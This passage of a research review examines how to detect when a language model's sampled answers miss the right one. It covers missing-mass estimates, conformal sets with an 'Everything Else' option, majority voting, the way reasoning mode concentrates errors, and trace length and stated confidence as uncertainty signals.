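In the first set of twenty, the missing mass is about 0.2 even if the right answer is the one that appeared twelve times and new answers would add nothing useful. It is also about 0.2 if the model has no tendency to give the right answer, in which case any new answers will be wrong too. With twenty identical wrong answers, the estimated missing mass is 0 even though the right answer is missing. Tan and colleagues studied these self-consistent errors, which Good-Turing cannot detect any better than semantic entropy can.

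The missing mass equals, on average, the chance that the correct answer has not been sampled if the model's probabilities are accurate, meaning that answers it gives a 5% probability are correct 5% of the time. A model's probabilities are not guaranteed to be accurate. Anything that makes its answers less varied lowers the missing mass, whether or not the correct answer has appeared. A lower temperature does this, and a reasoning trace may too.

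Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) add a similar caveat to their use of these methods in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. They search for short phrases that improve a prompt and estimate how many useful phrases they have yet to find. They get the phrases from online retrieval, a model's suggestions and prompts produced by an existing optimiser. They note that the estimate covers phrases this process has not yet drawn, but not phrases that no such process would reach. Sampling a language model's answers to a question is even narrower, because it uses one model with one prompt at one temperature.

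### When to stop, and when to admit that the answer could be anything

Missing mass becomes more useful when combined with questions whose answers are known. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) combines the two using conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of answers instead of one. The user chooses a target, such as 90%, and the method makes the sets large enough to contain the right answer at least that often.

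Ordinary conformal prediction selects a set of answers from a list of all possible ones. A language model supplies only its samples, and if they contain the right answer on just 70% of questions, no set drawn from them can contain it on 90%. Noorani and colleagues therefore add a catch-all option called "Everything Else", which stands for every answer not sampled. A set with the catch-all always counts as containing the right answer, but the user learns almost nothing from it, so the aim is to use the catch-all as rarely as possible.

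The method first sets how many samples to draw for each question. Each new answer removes its own probability from the missing mass, which falls by less and less as sampling continues. Noorani and colleagues estimate the next drop as 2N₂/t², where N₂ is the number of answers seen exactly twice and t is the number of samples so far. If twenty samples give seven different answers with counts of 10, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, two answers appear twice and the estimated drop is 4/400, or one percentage point. Sampling stops when the estimated drop falls below a threshold, which the researchers tune on known questions to keep the average number of samples within a limit.

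This rule draws more samples when they are likely to turn up something substantial. It stops early when the model keeps repeating one answer, because no answer then appears exactly twice. It also stops when every answer is different, because one more sample would hardly reduce the missing mass, even though it is very high. The rule needs a minimum number of samples to start from, because a single sample can't contain a pair.

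Next, the method scores each option, and options with lower scores enter the set first. A sampled answer scores 1 minus its estimated probability, and the catch-all scores 2 minus the estimated missing mass. Sampled answers therefore score between 0 and 1, and the catch-all between 1 and 2, so the catch-all always enters last.

To find the cut-off, the researchers run the model on a second group of known questions. For each question, they record the score of the right answer, or of the catch-all if the right answer was not sampled. For a target of 90%, they set the cut-off so that about 90% of these scores are at or below it. For a new question, the set includes every option whose score is at or below the cut-off. If the set includes the catch-all, the sampled answers add nothing to the coverage and can be left out.

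If the six answers in the earlier split of 12, 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 share the 0.8 left by the missing mass in proportion to their counts, the most common answer has a probability of 0.48 and a score of 0.52. The second scores 0.84, the other four score 0.96 each, and the catch-all scores 1.8. A cut-off of 0.9 would give a set of two answers, while a cut-off of 1.85 would include all six and the catch-all. If all twenty answers were identical, the catch-all would score 2, so a cut-off of 1.85 would give a set containing only the repeated answer.

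The guarantee holds despite this weakness because its proof assumes nothing about the model's quality. If the known questions and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they are random draws from the same source, the sets contain either the right answer or the catch-all at least as often as the target rate. But Noorani and colleagues assume that the model's distribution matches the true one when they derive the best stopping rule and scores, so a poor model makes the sets less informative.

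But the guarantee is an average over questions. Sets can meet a 90% target by being right on every easy question, even if they are wrong on most of the questions where the model is unanimous. The guarantee also no longer holds if users ask different kinds of questions from those in the known group. Unanimous errors can also make the method useless. Suppose the model repeats one wrong answer in every sample on 12% of the known questions. Each of these has the maximum score of 2, so a 90% target raises the cut-off to 2, and the set for every question then includes the catch-all.

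Noorani and colleagues tested the method on grade-school maths problems with Mixtral 8x7B, and on identifying geometric shapes and working out dates with Llama 3 8B. They compared it with two earlier conformal methods, CLM and SCOPE-Gen, with the same average number of samples for each. Neither earlier method allows for unseen answers, so they added the catch-all to both. The table shows how often each method had to use the catch-all.

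| Task and target | Noorani and colleagues | CLM | SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes, 60% | 7% | 40% | 38% |
| Grade-school maths, 95% | 16% | 70% | 61% |
| Dates, 70% | 25% | 32% | 51% |

The new method's actual coverage was within about a percentage point of the target on all three tasks. In the table, it has a large advantage over the earlier methods on two of the tasks, but those methods were not designed with a catch-all, and some of the figures vary a lot between random splits of the data.

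Higher coverage targets require the catch-all much more often. At 90%, the new method used it on 76% of the shape questions and 72% of the date questions. CLM used it on 77% and 63%, but its coverage on dates was only 84%. About three times in four, a user who insists on 90% coverage from a weak model will learn only that the answer could be anything. That high rate is warranted, but it comes mainly from the known questions, which show how often the model's samples miss the right answer. The missing mass only helps to decide which questions get the catch-all.

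### Problems that a thousand samples did not solve

If the model gives the right answer only rarely, more sampling should eventually find it. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues, 2026) compares more sampling with a method that deliberately changes the model's reasoning, using Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

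The DART method starts from a greedy trace that ended in a wrong answer. The model divides the trace into steps, and DART selects steps whose tokens had low probability, with a preference for early ones. It then shows the model a selected step, asks for a fundamentally different one to replace it, and lets the model continue greedily from there. DART solved some problems this way that none of 1,024 full traces sampled from scratch had solved.

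The researchers don't report how many such problems there were, and 1,024 failures don't show that the model would never have succeeded. If a problem had a one in a thousand chance of success per trace, all 1,024 traces would still fail 36% of the time. DART's prompt for the new step included the correct final answer, with an instruction not to reveal it. The researchers checked only whether the final answer was right, so a hint at the answer could have produced some of the successes.

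Aichberger and colleagues measured how much the hint, the correct answer included in the prompt, affects overall coverage. At the largest budget, DART solved 170 problems that greedy decoding had failed to solve. Without the hint, it solved 155 or 158, depending on whether the model first wrote a short plan. Ordinary resampling of the selected steps, without asking for a different approach, solved 148. Asking for a different step therefore seems to help slightly, even without the hint.

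Full sampling solved more problems in total than DART when it had enough traces. Greedy decoding solved 224 problems. Adding DART raised the total to 394, and adding full sampling instead raised it to 417 at the largest number of traces with a reported total. Repeated sampling therefore finds many right answers to competition maths problems that the greedy trace missed. On a larger and harder set, with about eight traces per problem, DART solved 48% of the problems that greedy decoding had failed and full sampling solved 35%, but DART used 39% more computation per problem. All these figures count a problem as solved if any trace reaches the right answer, so a user without the answer key would still have to work out which trace was right.

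Repeated sampling did less well on obscure facts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They drew 1,000 samples per question at a temperature of 1. On 56% of the questions, every sample was wrong. By the bound above, the right answer to a typical one of these questions probably had less than a 0.3% chance of appearing in any one sample. Drawing more samples would have helped little. For one model's answers about authors, the last 200 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers found.

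Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer to the list by hand and tested whether a probe could tell it from the wrong ones. They trained the probe on the hidden state the model produces when it processes a question together with a proposed answer. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The figure fell to 7.2% when they also required the model to give the right answer's exact wording a probability below 1%.

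In one example, the question was which company made the Volvo B58, a bus. The reference answer is "Volvo Buses", but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. It did produce "Volvo", which also counts as correct, so the example falls outside the 9%. P(True) was 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group". The probe scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.47 and "BMW" at 0.02, so it ranked them correctly, although a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected both.

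Gekhman and colleagues describe the 9% as facts the model knows perfectly but fails to generate, which may be too strong. The 9% amounts to about one in six of the questions on which every sample was wrong. If there were only five wrong candidates, a random ranking would also put the right answer first one time in six. A thousand samples on a hard question will usually contain more than five different answers, so chance could explain part of the result but is unlikely to explain all of it. Mislabeling a single candidate can also change whether the ranking counts as perfect.

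Even if the knowledge is real, it is hard to use. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and taking the most common of the 1,000 samples raised this only to 22.0%. Letting the probe choose among the samples gave 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the candidates wherever it was missing raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, but a developer who doesn't already know the right answer can't add it.

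## The same model with reasoning switched on and off

A reasoning trace can lead a model to a right answer it would otherwise have missed. It can also lead repeated samples to the same wrong answer, the kind of error Tan and colleagues found hardest to detect. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one doesn't separate these effects, because the two usually differ in many other ways, including size and training data.

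Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off without changing the model's parameters. Althoubi tested Qwen3 with 8 and 32 billion parameters and added four models without a switch: two Olmo-3-Think models, which always reason, and two Gemma 3 models, which had no reasoning training. With each Qwen3 mode counted separately, there were eight models. Each gave eight answers to each of 1,171 problems, which made 74,944 samples. The problems came from three sets of competition maths (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice sets, GPQA Diamond (four options per question) and MMLU-Pro (ten).

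The model still reasons with the switch off. The 8B model wrote an average of 1,674 tokens per problem with it off and 7,066 with it on, so the study compares short reasoning with long reasoning. The study is a single-author preprint, and it covers only models that anyone can download, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

### How often two wrong answers match

Althoubi's main measure is the collision index, the probability that two wrong samples for the same problem give the same wrong answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

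C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ [n(n − 1)]

Suppose two of eight samples are right and the six wrong ones split 4/1/1. The sum is 4 × 3 + 0 + 0 = 12, and n(n − 1) is 6 × 5 = 30, so the index is 0.4. It would be 0 if all six wrong answers differed and 1 if they all matched. With the 4/1/1 split, a majority vote over the eight samples returns the wrong answer that appeared four times. If all six wrong answers differed, the vote would return the right answer because it appeared twice and each wrong answer only once.

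The table shows the index for both modes, along with the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right.

| Benchmark and model size | Collision index, off | Collision index, on | Fewer than half right, off | Fewer than half right, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 8B | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH-500, 32B | 0.30 | 0.49 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME, 8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
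| AIME, 32B | 0.10 | 0.19 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC, 8B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC, 32B | 0.16 | 0.59 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, 8B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, 32B | 0.61 | 0.74 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 0.59 | 0.77 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

The index rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. If reasoning made no difference, the chance of ten rises in ten comparisons would be 1 in 1,024. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the two model sizes answered the same problems and probably behave similarly in many ways.

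The two modes also fail on different problems. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers to 117 problems with reasoning off but to only 25 with it on. Those 25 may be harder, and harder problems may have more tempting wrong answers. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on only the problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.124. Only three of the nine rises are clearly above zero by the intervals in Althoubi's table (four according to the caption), so their consistency is more persuasive than any single result.

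Even on the same problem, though, the index can rise without any wrong answer becoming more common. Suppose that with reasoning off all eight samples are wrong, three with the same answer and five with answers that appear once. The index is 6/56, or 0.11. If reasoning corrects the five one-off errors and leaves the other three, the index rises to 1, although the repeated answer still appears three times. Reasoning may mostly remove slips and leave misconceptions in place. Whether it does that or pushes more samples towards one wrong answer, checking whether samples agree would be less likely to expose the errors that remain.

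The same doubt applies to a fall in the number of distinct answers. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave 522 distinct answers with reasoning off and 339 with it on, which Althoubi presents as a collapse in diversity. The count must include right answers, because the reported accuracy implies only about 150 wrong samples with reasoning on, compared with about 590 with it off. That drop of 440 wrong samples would reduce the number of distinct answers even if the errors were just as varied.

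### Why voting does not get worse overall

If reasoning models' errors are more concentrated, a majority vote should help them less. On MATH-500, however, going from one sample to a vote of eight gave both the four reasoning models and the other four about a quarter of their possible gain. Accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and by 3.5 points for the others, but the reasoning models had less to gain because they already answered about 96% of the problems correctly.

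Althoubi attributes this to two opposing effects of reasoning. It concentrates the errors on fewer wrong answers, which makes them harder to outvote, but it also leaves fewer problems where the distribution of errors matters. When most samples are right, the vote almost always succeeds regardless of that distribution. Althoubi calls the problems with fewer than half their samples right the danger zone. Averaged over the ten comparisons, reasoning shrank it from 36.9% of problems to 13.6%, a factor of 2.7. On the multiple-choice sets, the factor was only about 1.4 to 1.6.

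The danger zone also includes problems on which all eight samples are wrong, so no vote can succeed. Althoubi's counts imply that the 8B model had more than 150 such problems with reasoning off, about half of its danger zone, and at most about 100 with reasoning on. Reasoning therefore produced right answers that had been missing from the samples, which helped more than any vote could. Eight samples are too few to tell whether the model could have given those answers with reasoning off.

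Concentrated errors do seem to make voting less accurate when the outcome is still open. On problems where at least one sample but fewer than half were right, the 8B model's vote was right 6.7% of the time with reasoning and 13.0% without it. For the 32B model, the figures were 14.9% and 20.1%. Althoubi treats this only as supporting evidence because the reasoning models have few such problems.

### When the majority is wrong

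Taking a vote among a model's samples can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, neither of which is a reasoning model, 64 times on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. The vote was right less often than a single sample on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

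Suppose the right answer has a 30% chance per sample and one wrong answer has 45%. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over many samples is almost never right, so voting loses nearly 30 points. If the two probabilities are swapped, voting gains nearly 55 points. Voting can therefore raise average accuracy even when it hurts on more questions than it helps.

In a second run with Qwen, the right answer was missing from the samples on only ten of the 198 questions, which is not surprising with four options. Most of these failures are therefore cases where the right answer appeared among the samples but was not the most common. Agreement among the samples predicted these cases poorly. On questions where at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, hardly better than guessing.

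Bahuguna leaves the explanation open, and Althoubi proposes that it is concentrated errors. Concentration may well be involved, but reasoning mode can't be causing it in Bahuguna's models, because they don't have one. Bahuguna could not test reasoning models, which were either unavailable through the commercial service or used up their token limits before answering.

Stronger models also make errors that checking for agreement would miss. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) put finance exam questions to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, varying the wording, the language and the order of the options. Of 2,014 errors, 60% were on questions where the answers were highly consistent. Still, the odds of an error were about eight times higher when consistency was low. The test varied the questions instead of resampling answers to the same question, and it didn't compare the models with reasoning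 on and off.

### Training that narrows the search

Training can also make a model's output less varied. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes many solutions and a program rewards those whose final answers are right. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after this training. The earlier versions had only learned to imitate another model's traces. They sampled 128 continuations of each of 200 partly finished maths solutions and grouped them by meaning. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B produced about two fewer distinct continuations per solution on average, and Gemma 3 12B about eight fewer.

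A test with mazes shows the trade-off more clearly. A version of Qwen3-8B solved 7.6% of the mazes before reinforcement learning and 13.0% afterwards. When Saha and colleagues blocked all moves into walls, the model solved 62.6% before reinforcement learning and 39.2% afterwards. Reinforcement learning had made the model better at avoiding illegal moves but less likely to try different legal ones. It had also raised the probability of reversing out of a dead end from 0.7% to 15.4%. Trying fewer routes is a disadvantage when the solution lies off the usual path, but turning back more readily could help.

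Qwen3's two modes share the same training, so reinforcement learning can't explain the difference between them. Saha and colleagues also chose their starting points from traces that reached correct answers, so their maths results don't show whether errors became more concentrated.

### Giving confident samples more votes

When a wrong answer wins the majority vote, a developer could try to recover the right one by giving more weight to confident samples. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) argues that weighted voting works better than picking the single response with the best quality score, because scattered errors still cancel out in a vote.

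Althoubi tested seven weighted votes. Six used one signal each: a hidden-state probe, the entropy of the answer's tokens, the answer's log-probability, trace length, agreement and the number of hedging words. The seventh used a fitted combination of all six. Testing each vote on eight models and five benchmarks gave 280 comparisons with a plain majority vote. None showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Even before correction, only five passed the usual 5% threshold, and chance alone could have produced 14.

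The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time, so the tests had few cases that could show a difference. When the votes disagreed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in the rest of those cases, weighting added about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Weighting may therefore help slightly, but not enough to matter much.

Discarding the least confident samples before voting, which Althoubi did not test, doesn't seem to help reliably either. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) examined DeepConf, which averages a model's confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each sample by its lowest average. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters generated 16 samples per problem. On 200 MATH-500 problems, voting with all 16 samples was right 92.0% of the time, and voting after filtering by DeepConf or any other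 score was right 89.0% to 92.0% of the time. On grade-school problems, filtered votes were right 87.7% to 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.0% for the full vote, but no score helped consistently.

On the MATH-500 problems, even perfect selection would have raised accuracy only to 92.5%, because none of the 16 traces reached the right answer on the remaining 7.5%.

Confidence may also separate right answers from wrong ones better across questions than among several answers to the same question. Bahuguna measured the chosen option letter's lead in log-probability over the next best letter. Across all questions, the lead was above 10 nats in 82% of right samples and 76% of wrong ones. Within a question, Bahuguna found no detectable difference in the lead between right and wrong samples. The reasoning trace has usually determined the answer before the model writes the letter, so even samples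 that disagreed with the majority typically had a lead of at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to one.

This may also explain why the coefficient for answer log-probability changed sign in one of Althoubi's results. In the combination fitted for the 8B model, a higher log-probability counted in favour of an answer with reasoning off (+0.129) and against it with reasoning on (−0.176). At 32B, it counted against the answer in both modes. If the reasoning trace already determines the answer, a high final probability may show only how strongly it does so. But each coefficient comes from a single fit, without a margin of error. The combination also includes agreement and length, so a negative coefficient doesn't establish that high probability predicts errors when used alone.

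Regenerating part of a trace is more promising. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes a method that cuts each trace partway through, has the model complete it again, and weights answers by how often they recur. The new endings can add answers that were missing from the first samples. Bahuguna cites such an experiment by Iwase and colleagues, in which traces with correct answers reproduced them more often than traces with wrong answers did, for all 20 model-benchmark pairs. The AUROC within a problem ranged from 0.54, barely above chance, to 0.80. An error that recurs in every new ending would still get full weight.

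### Long traces and hedging words

Unlike agreement between samples, trace length could in principle flag a wrong answer that appears in every sample, because the model might write more when it gets a problem wrong. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median trace for a wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median trace for a right one, depending on the benchmark. The lengths overlapped substantially, so a long trace is weak evidence that any single answer is wrong.

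Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* that trace length becomes a useful signal of uncertainty only after reasoning training. For OpenThinker2-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, length had an average AUROC of 0.73 across ten datasets. Across four reasoning models, putting length and the model's stated confidence on the same scale and adding them gave the best score in 110 of 120 comparisons.

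Althoubi's results on MATH-500 conflict with the claim about training. Length had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93 for all eight models, and Gemma 3 27B, which had no reasoning training, had the highest. On the multiple-choice sets, the AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. Althoubi concludes that task format matters more than training, since maths problems vary widely in how much working they need.

Format can't be the whole explanation, however, because Devic and colleagues found that length had an AUROC of 0.81 for OpenThinker2-32B on TriviaQA, whose questions are open-ended. In a smaller experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning raised length's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.54 to between 0.64 and 0.68. Reasoning training therefore seems to make length more informative on factual questions, even though length can work well in maths without that training.

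Some of the signal comes from the difficulty of the problem, but when Devic and colleagues grouped maths problems by difficulty, as rated by GPT-4o, trace length still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones within each group. In Mallappa's experiment, ranking traces for the same problem from shortest to longest gave an AUROC of 0.72 on MATH-500. DeepConf's score gave 0.59, which fell to 0.49 after adjustment for length. That score is the lowest of many averages, which tends to fall as a trace gets longer, so in this experiment it was mostly a less effective measure of length.

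*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared traces that followed the same plan. For most of the reasoning models tested, longer versions were no less accurate. A long trace may therefore be a sign that the model chose a difficult plan or changed plans, rather than a cause of errors.

Counts of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" also partly reflect length, because longer traces contain more of them. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, Althoubi got an AUROC of 0.81 by counting these words, but only 0.47 after adjusting for length. But with length held constant, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found more hedging per thousand characters in wrong traces on one set of puzzles, and no clear difference on another task. *SELFDOUBT* proposes comparing how often the model expresses doubt in a trace with how often it checks its work, on the reasoning that a doubt the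 model goes on to check is less worrying.

None of these studies tested length or hedging separately on errors that the model repeats in every sample, so it is unknown how useful either signal is for those errors. A model that confidently recalls a misconception might well write a short trace with no hedging.

### How lucky guesses limit the AUROC

On a multiple-choice test, a model can be right by luck, and a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Althoubi uses this to estimate the highest AUROC that a confidence score could reach. Let a be the model's accuracy and c the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.25 with four options. If the model either knows the answer or guesses at random, the share of questions it knows is

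K = (a − c) ÷ (1 − c)

A perfect score would rank every known answer above every wrong one, but it could rank lucky guesses no better than chance. The ceiling is therefore

K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a

Gemma 3 12B answered 38.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly, so K is 0.136/0.75, or 0.181. Of its right answers, 47% were known and 53% were lucky guesses, which puts the ceiling at 0.47 + 0.53/2, or about 0.735. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.605, which is less disappointing when the maximum is 0.735 rather than 1. In all 16 combinations of model and multiple-choice set, agreement's AUROC was below the ceiling.

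The formula assumes that errors are random guesses, but errors caused by misconceptions are not random. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers and always chooses the same tempting wrong option on the rest. The formula gives a K of 0.2 and a ceiling of 0.75, but the model made no lucky guesses, so a perfect score could reach 1. The ceiling is therefore more of a rough guide than a strict limit, because models often repeat their errors.

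The ceiling also can't explain why switching reasoning on slightly lowered agreement's AUROC. For the 8B model, it fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four benchmarks combined. It fell by similar amounts for the 32B model. On GPQA Diamond, reasoning raised the ceiling by raising accuracy, yet agreement's AUROC barely changed.

### Using a score on another family of models

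Combining the six signals did not improve on agreement alone for new kinds of questions. Althoubi fitted the combination on MATH-500, and its average AUROC on the other four benchmarks was 0.0003 lower than that of agreement alone.

The combined score kept most of its ranking ability when Althoubi fitted it on one model family and applied it to another. Five of the six transfers had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.86, and the sixth, from Gemma to Qwen, had 0.73. Calibration transferred less reliably. A score fitted on Gemma and applied to Olmo had a calibration error of 0.343, compared with 0.097 for one fitted on Olmo itself. A score fitted on Qwen was as well calibrated on Olmo as one fitted on Olmo, so transfer doesn't always worsen calibration, but a developer would need questions with known answers to check whether it had. Without them, a threshold that lets through few errors from one model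 could let through many from another.

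## What models say about their own confidence

A model that gives the same wrong answer in every sample can still report low confidence in it. Asking for its confidence takes only one answer and no access to the model's internals. Researchers have reported that reasoning traces can make stated confidence either more or less accurate. A trace might help by giving the model a chance to check its answer, but it might hurt if the model spends it collecting arguments for an answer it settled on at the start.

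### Better calibration with reasoning

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of six sets: TriviaQA and NonambigQA, which are factual, and the maths and non-maths parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which are multiple-choice. They prompted each model to reason about the question, assess its confidence, and then choose one of ten labels, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). By the researchers' count, the reasoning model had a better calibration error, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons.

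Some of those comparisons are doubtful because the figures for Qwen3's reasoning mode match those for another model, QwQ, to three decimal places on all six sets. One set of results is probably a copying error. A second experiment, which used labels without percentages, gives separate figures for Qwen3. Switching reasoning on reduced its calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778. Accuracy rose only from 71.7% to 74.2%, so most of the improvement must have come from the confidence reports. In the main experiment, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate on NonambigQA than its ordinary counterpart (57% against 64%), but it had a lower calibration error and a higher AUROC.

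The benefit to calibration depends on how the model has to express its confidence. The table shows the calibration error on NonambigQA when the models chose a phrase and when they wrote a probability such as 0.95.

| Ordinary and reasoning model | Phrase, ordinary | Phrase, reasoning | Number, ordinary | Number, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.259 | 0.219 | 0.374 | 0.380 |
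| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | 0.222 | 0.143 | 0.217 | 0.306 |
| EXAONE 3.5 and EXAONE Deep | 0.295 | 0.302 | 0.357 | 0.330 |
| Qwen3, reasoning off and on | 0.370 | 0.246 | 0.379 | 0.380 |

When models stated their confidence as numbers, reasoning improved calibration for only one of the four pairs on this set, and it made GLM's clearly worse. On TriviaQA it still improved calibration for all four. Reasoning raised AUROC in all eight numeric comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.15. It therefore seems to improve the ranking of answers more reliably than it improves calibration.

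### What the trace contributes

Yoon and colleagues also cut each trace at every tenth of its length and made the model answer and rate its confidence. They used the two factual datasets, where stopping early doesn't change accuracy much. For the reasoning models, calibration and ranking mostly improved steadily as the trace went on. The ordinary models showed no such trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had done any reasoning.

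In one trace, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answers a question about who set up the Athenian council of 500. It gives the correct answer, "Cleisthenes", at every point where the researchers stop it. Its confidence rises when it adds a supporting detail, drops when it mentions Pericles, and rises again when it rules him out because he came later.

To see which parts of the trace matter, the researchers edited this model's traces and asked it again for its answer and confidence. In some edits, they removed the part where the model assesses its own confidence. In others, they had GPT-4.1 remove either the expressions of doubt or the detours (the alternatives the model considered and the steps it took back).

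| Trace shown to the model | TriviaQA, calibration error | TriviaQA, AUROC | NonambigQA, calibration error | NonambigQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without expressions of doubt | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without detours | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

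Removing the detours made calibration about as bad as it was with no trace, although accuracy didn't fall. Explicit reasoning about confidence made little difference. Removing expressions of doubt made the model overconfident but improved how well its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. This was because it then used almost only two labels, 95% for answers that were generally right and 65% for answers that were generally wrong.

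The edit that removed detours kept only the material that supported the final answer. Anyone who reads one side of an argument is likely to become more confident, so the result is less surprising, but it is still relevant to missing hypotheses. If a model never generates an alternative to its answer, its trace may look much like these edited traces, and its confidence may be too high for the same reason. Yoon and colleagues didn't record whether the rejected alternatives included the right answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether considering a wrong alternative is enough to prevent overconfidence.

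Considering alternatives can also help models that had no reasoning training. When the prompt included three of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces as examples, GLM-4's calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Making a reasoning model continue by adding "Wait" to the end of its trace brought no consistent improvement.

### Rising confidence in answers that stay wrong

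Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They tested four reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini) on five sets of questions, ranging from school science to SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 100 under four different prompts. They typically reported more than 85%, even when they were wrong.

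Mei and colleagues tested o3-mini and Claude at low, medium and high levels of reasoning, then selected the questions that a model got wrong at all three levels. Because accuracy on these questions is zero by construction, the calibration error equals the average stated confidence. Between low and high reasoning, this confidence rose by about 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, although the answers stayed wrong.

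The same study found that more reasoning improved calibration on average across all questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and the calibration error fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, the calibration error rose much more than accuracy did.

Both findings can be true at once. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right with little reasoning and states 80% confidence in every answer. With more reasoning, it gets those 60 and another 15 right, and states 87% confidence in every answer. Its overall calibration error falls from 0.20 to 0.12, but on the 25 questions it gets wrong both times, the error rises from 0.80 to 0.87. Anyone who measures only those 25 questions will conclude that reasoning makes calibration worse, because they have left out the 15 questions that reasoning corrected.

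So Mei and colleagues contradict Yoon and colleagues less directly than their conclusions suggest. Yoon and colleagues also mostly compared reasoning with little or no reasoning, while Mei and colleagues had models that already reasoned do more of it, which is closer to the "Wait" experiment that brought no consistent gain. Mei and colleagues asked for confidence as a number, the format in which Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning had the weakest effect on calibration. Mei and colleagues didn't report AUROC, so reasoning may have improved their models' ranking of answers while confidence levels rose.

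But the questions the model still gets wrong matter most for detecting missing hypotheses. A developer who gives the model more time to think, hoping it will report less confidence on questions it can't answer, may get a more confident wrong answer. Mei and colleagues didn't check whether the right answer appeared in the traces, so the model may have considered and rejected it in some of these cases.

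In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) propose that "hypothesis lock-in" explains rising confidence. In their account, the first few tokens of a reasoning trace commit the model to an answer, and each later token is more likely to fit the earlier ones. A longer trace therefore contains more support for the answer, and the model reports higher confidence, even though the chance that the answer is right was fixed at the start.

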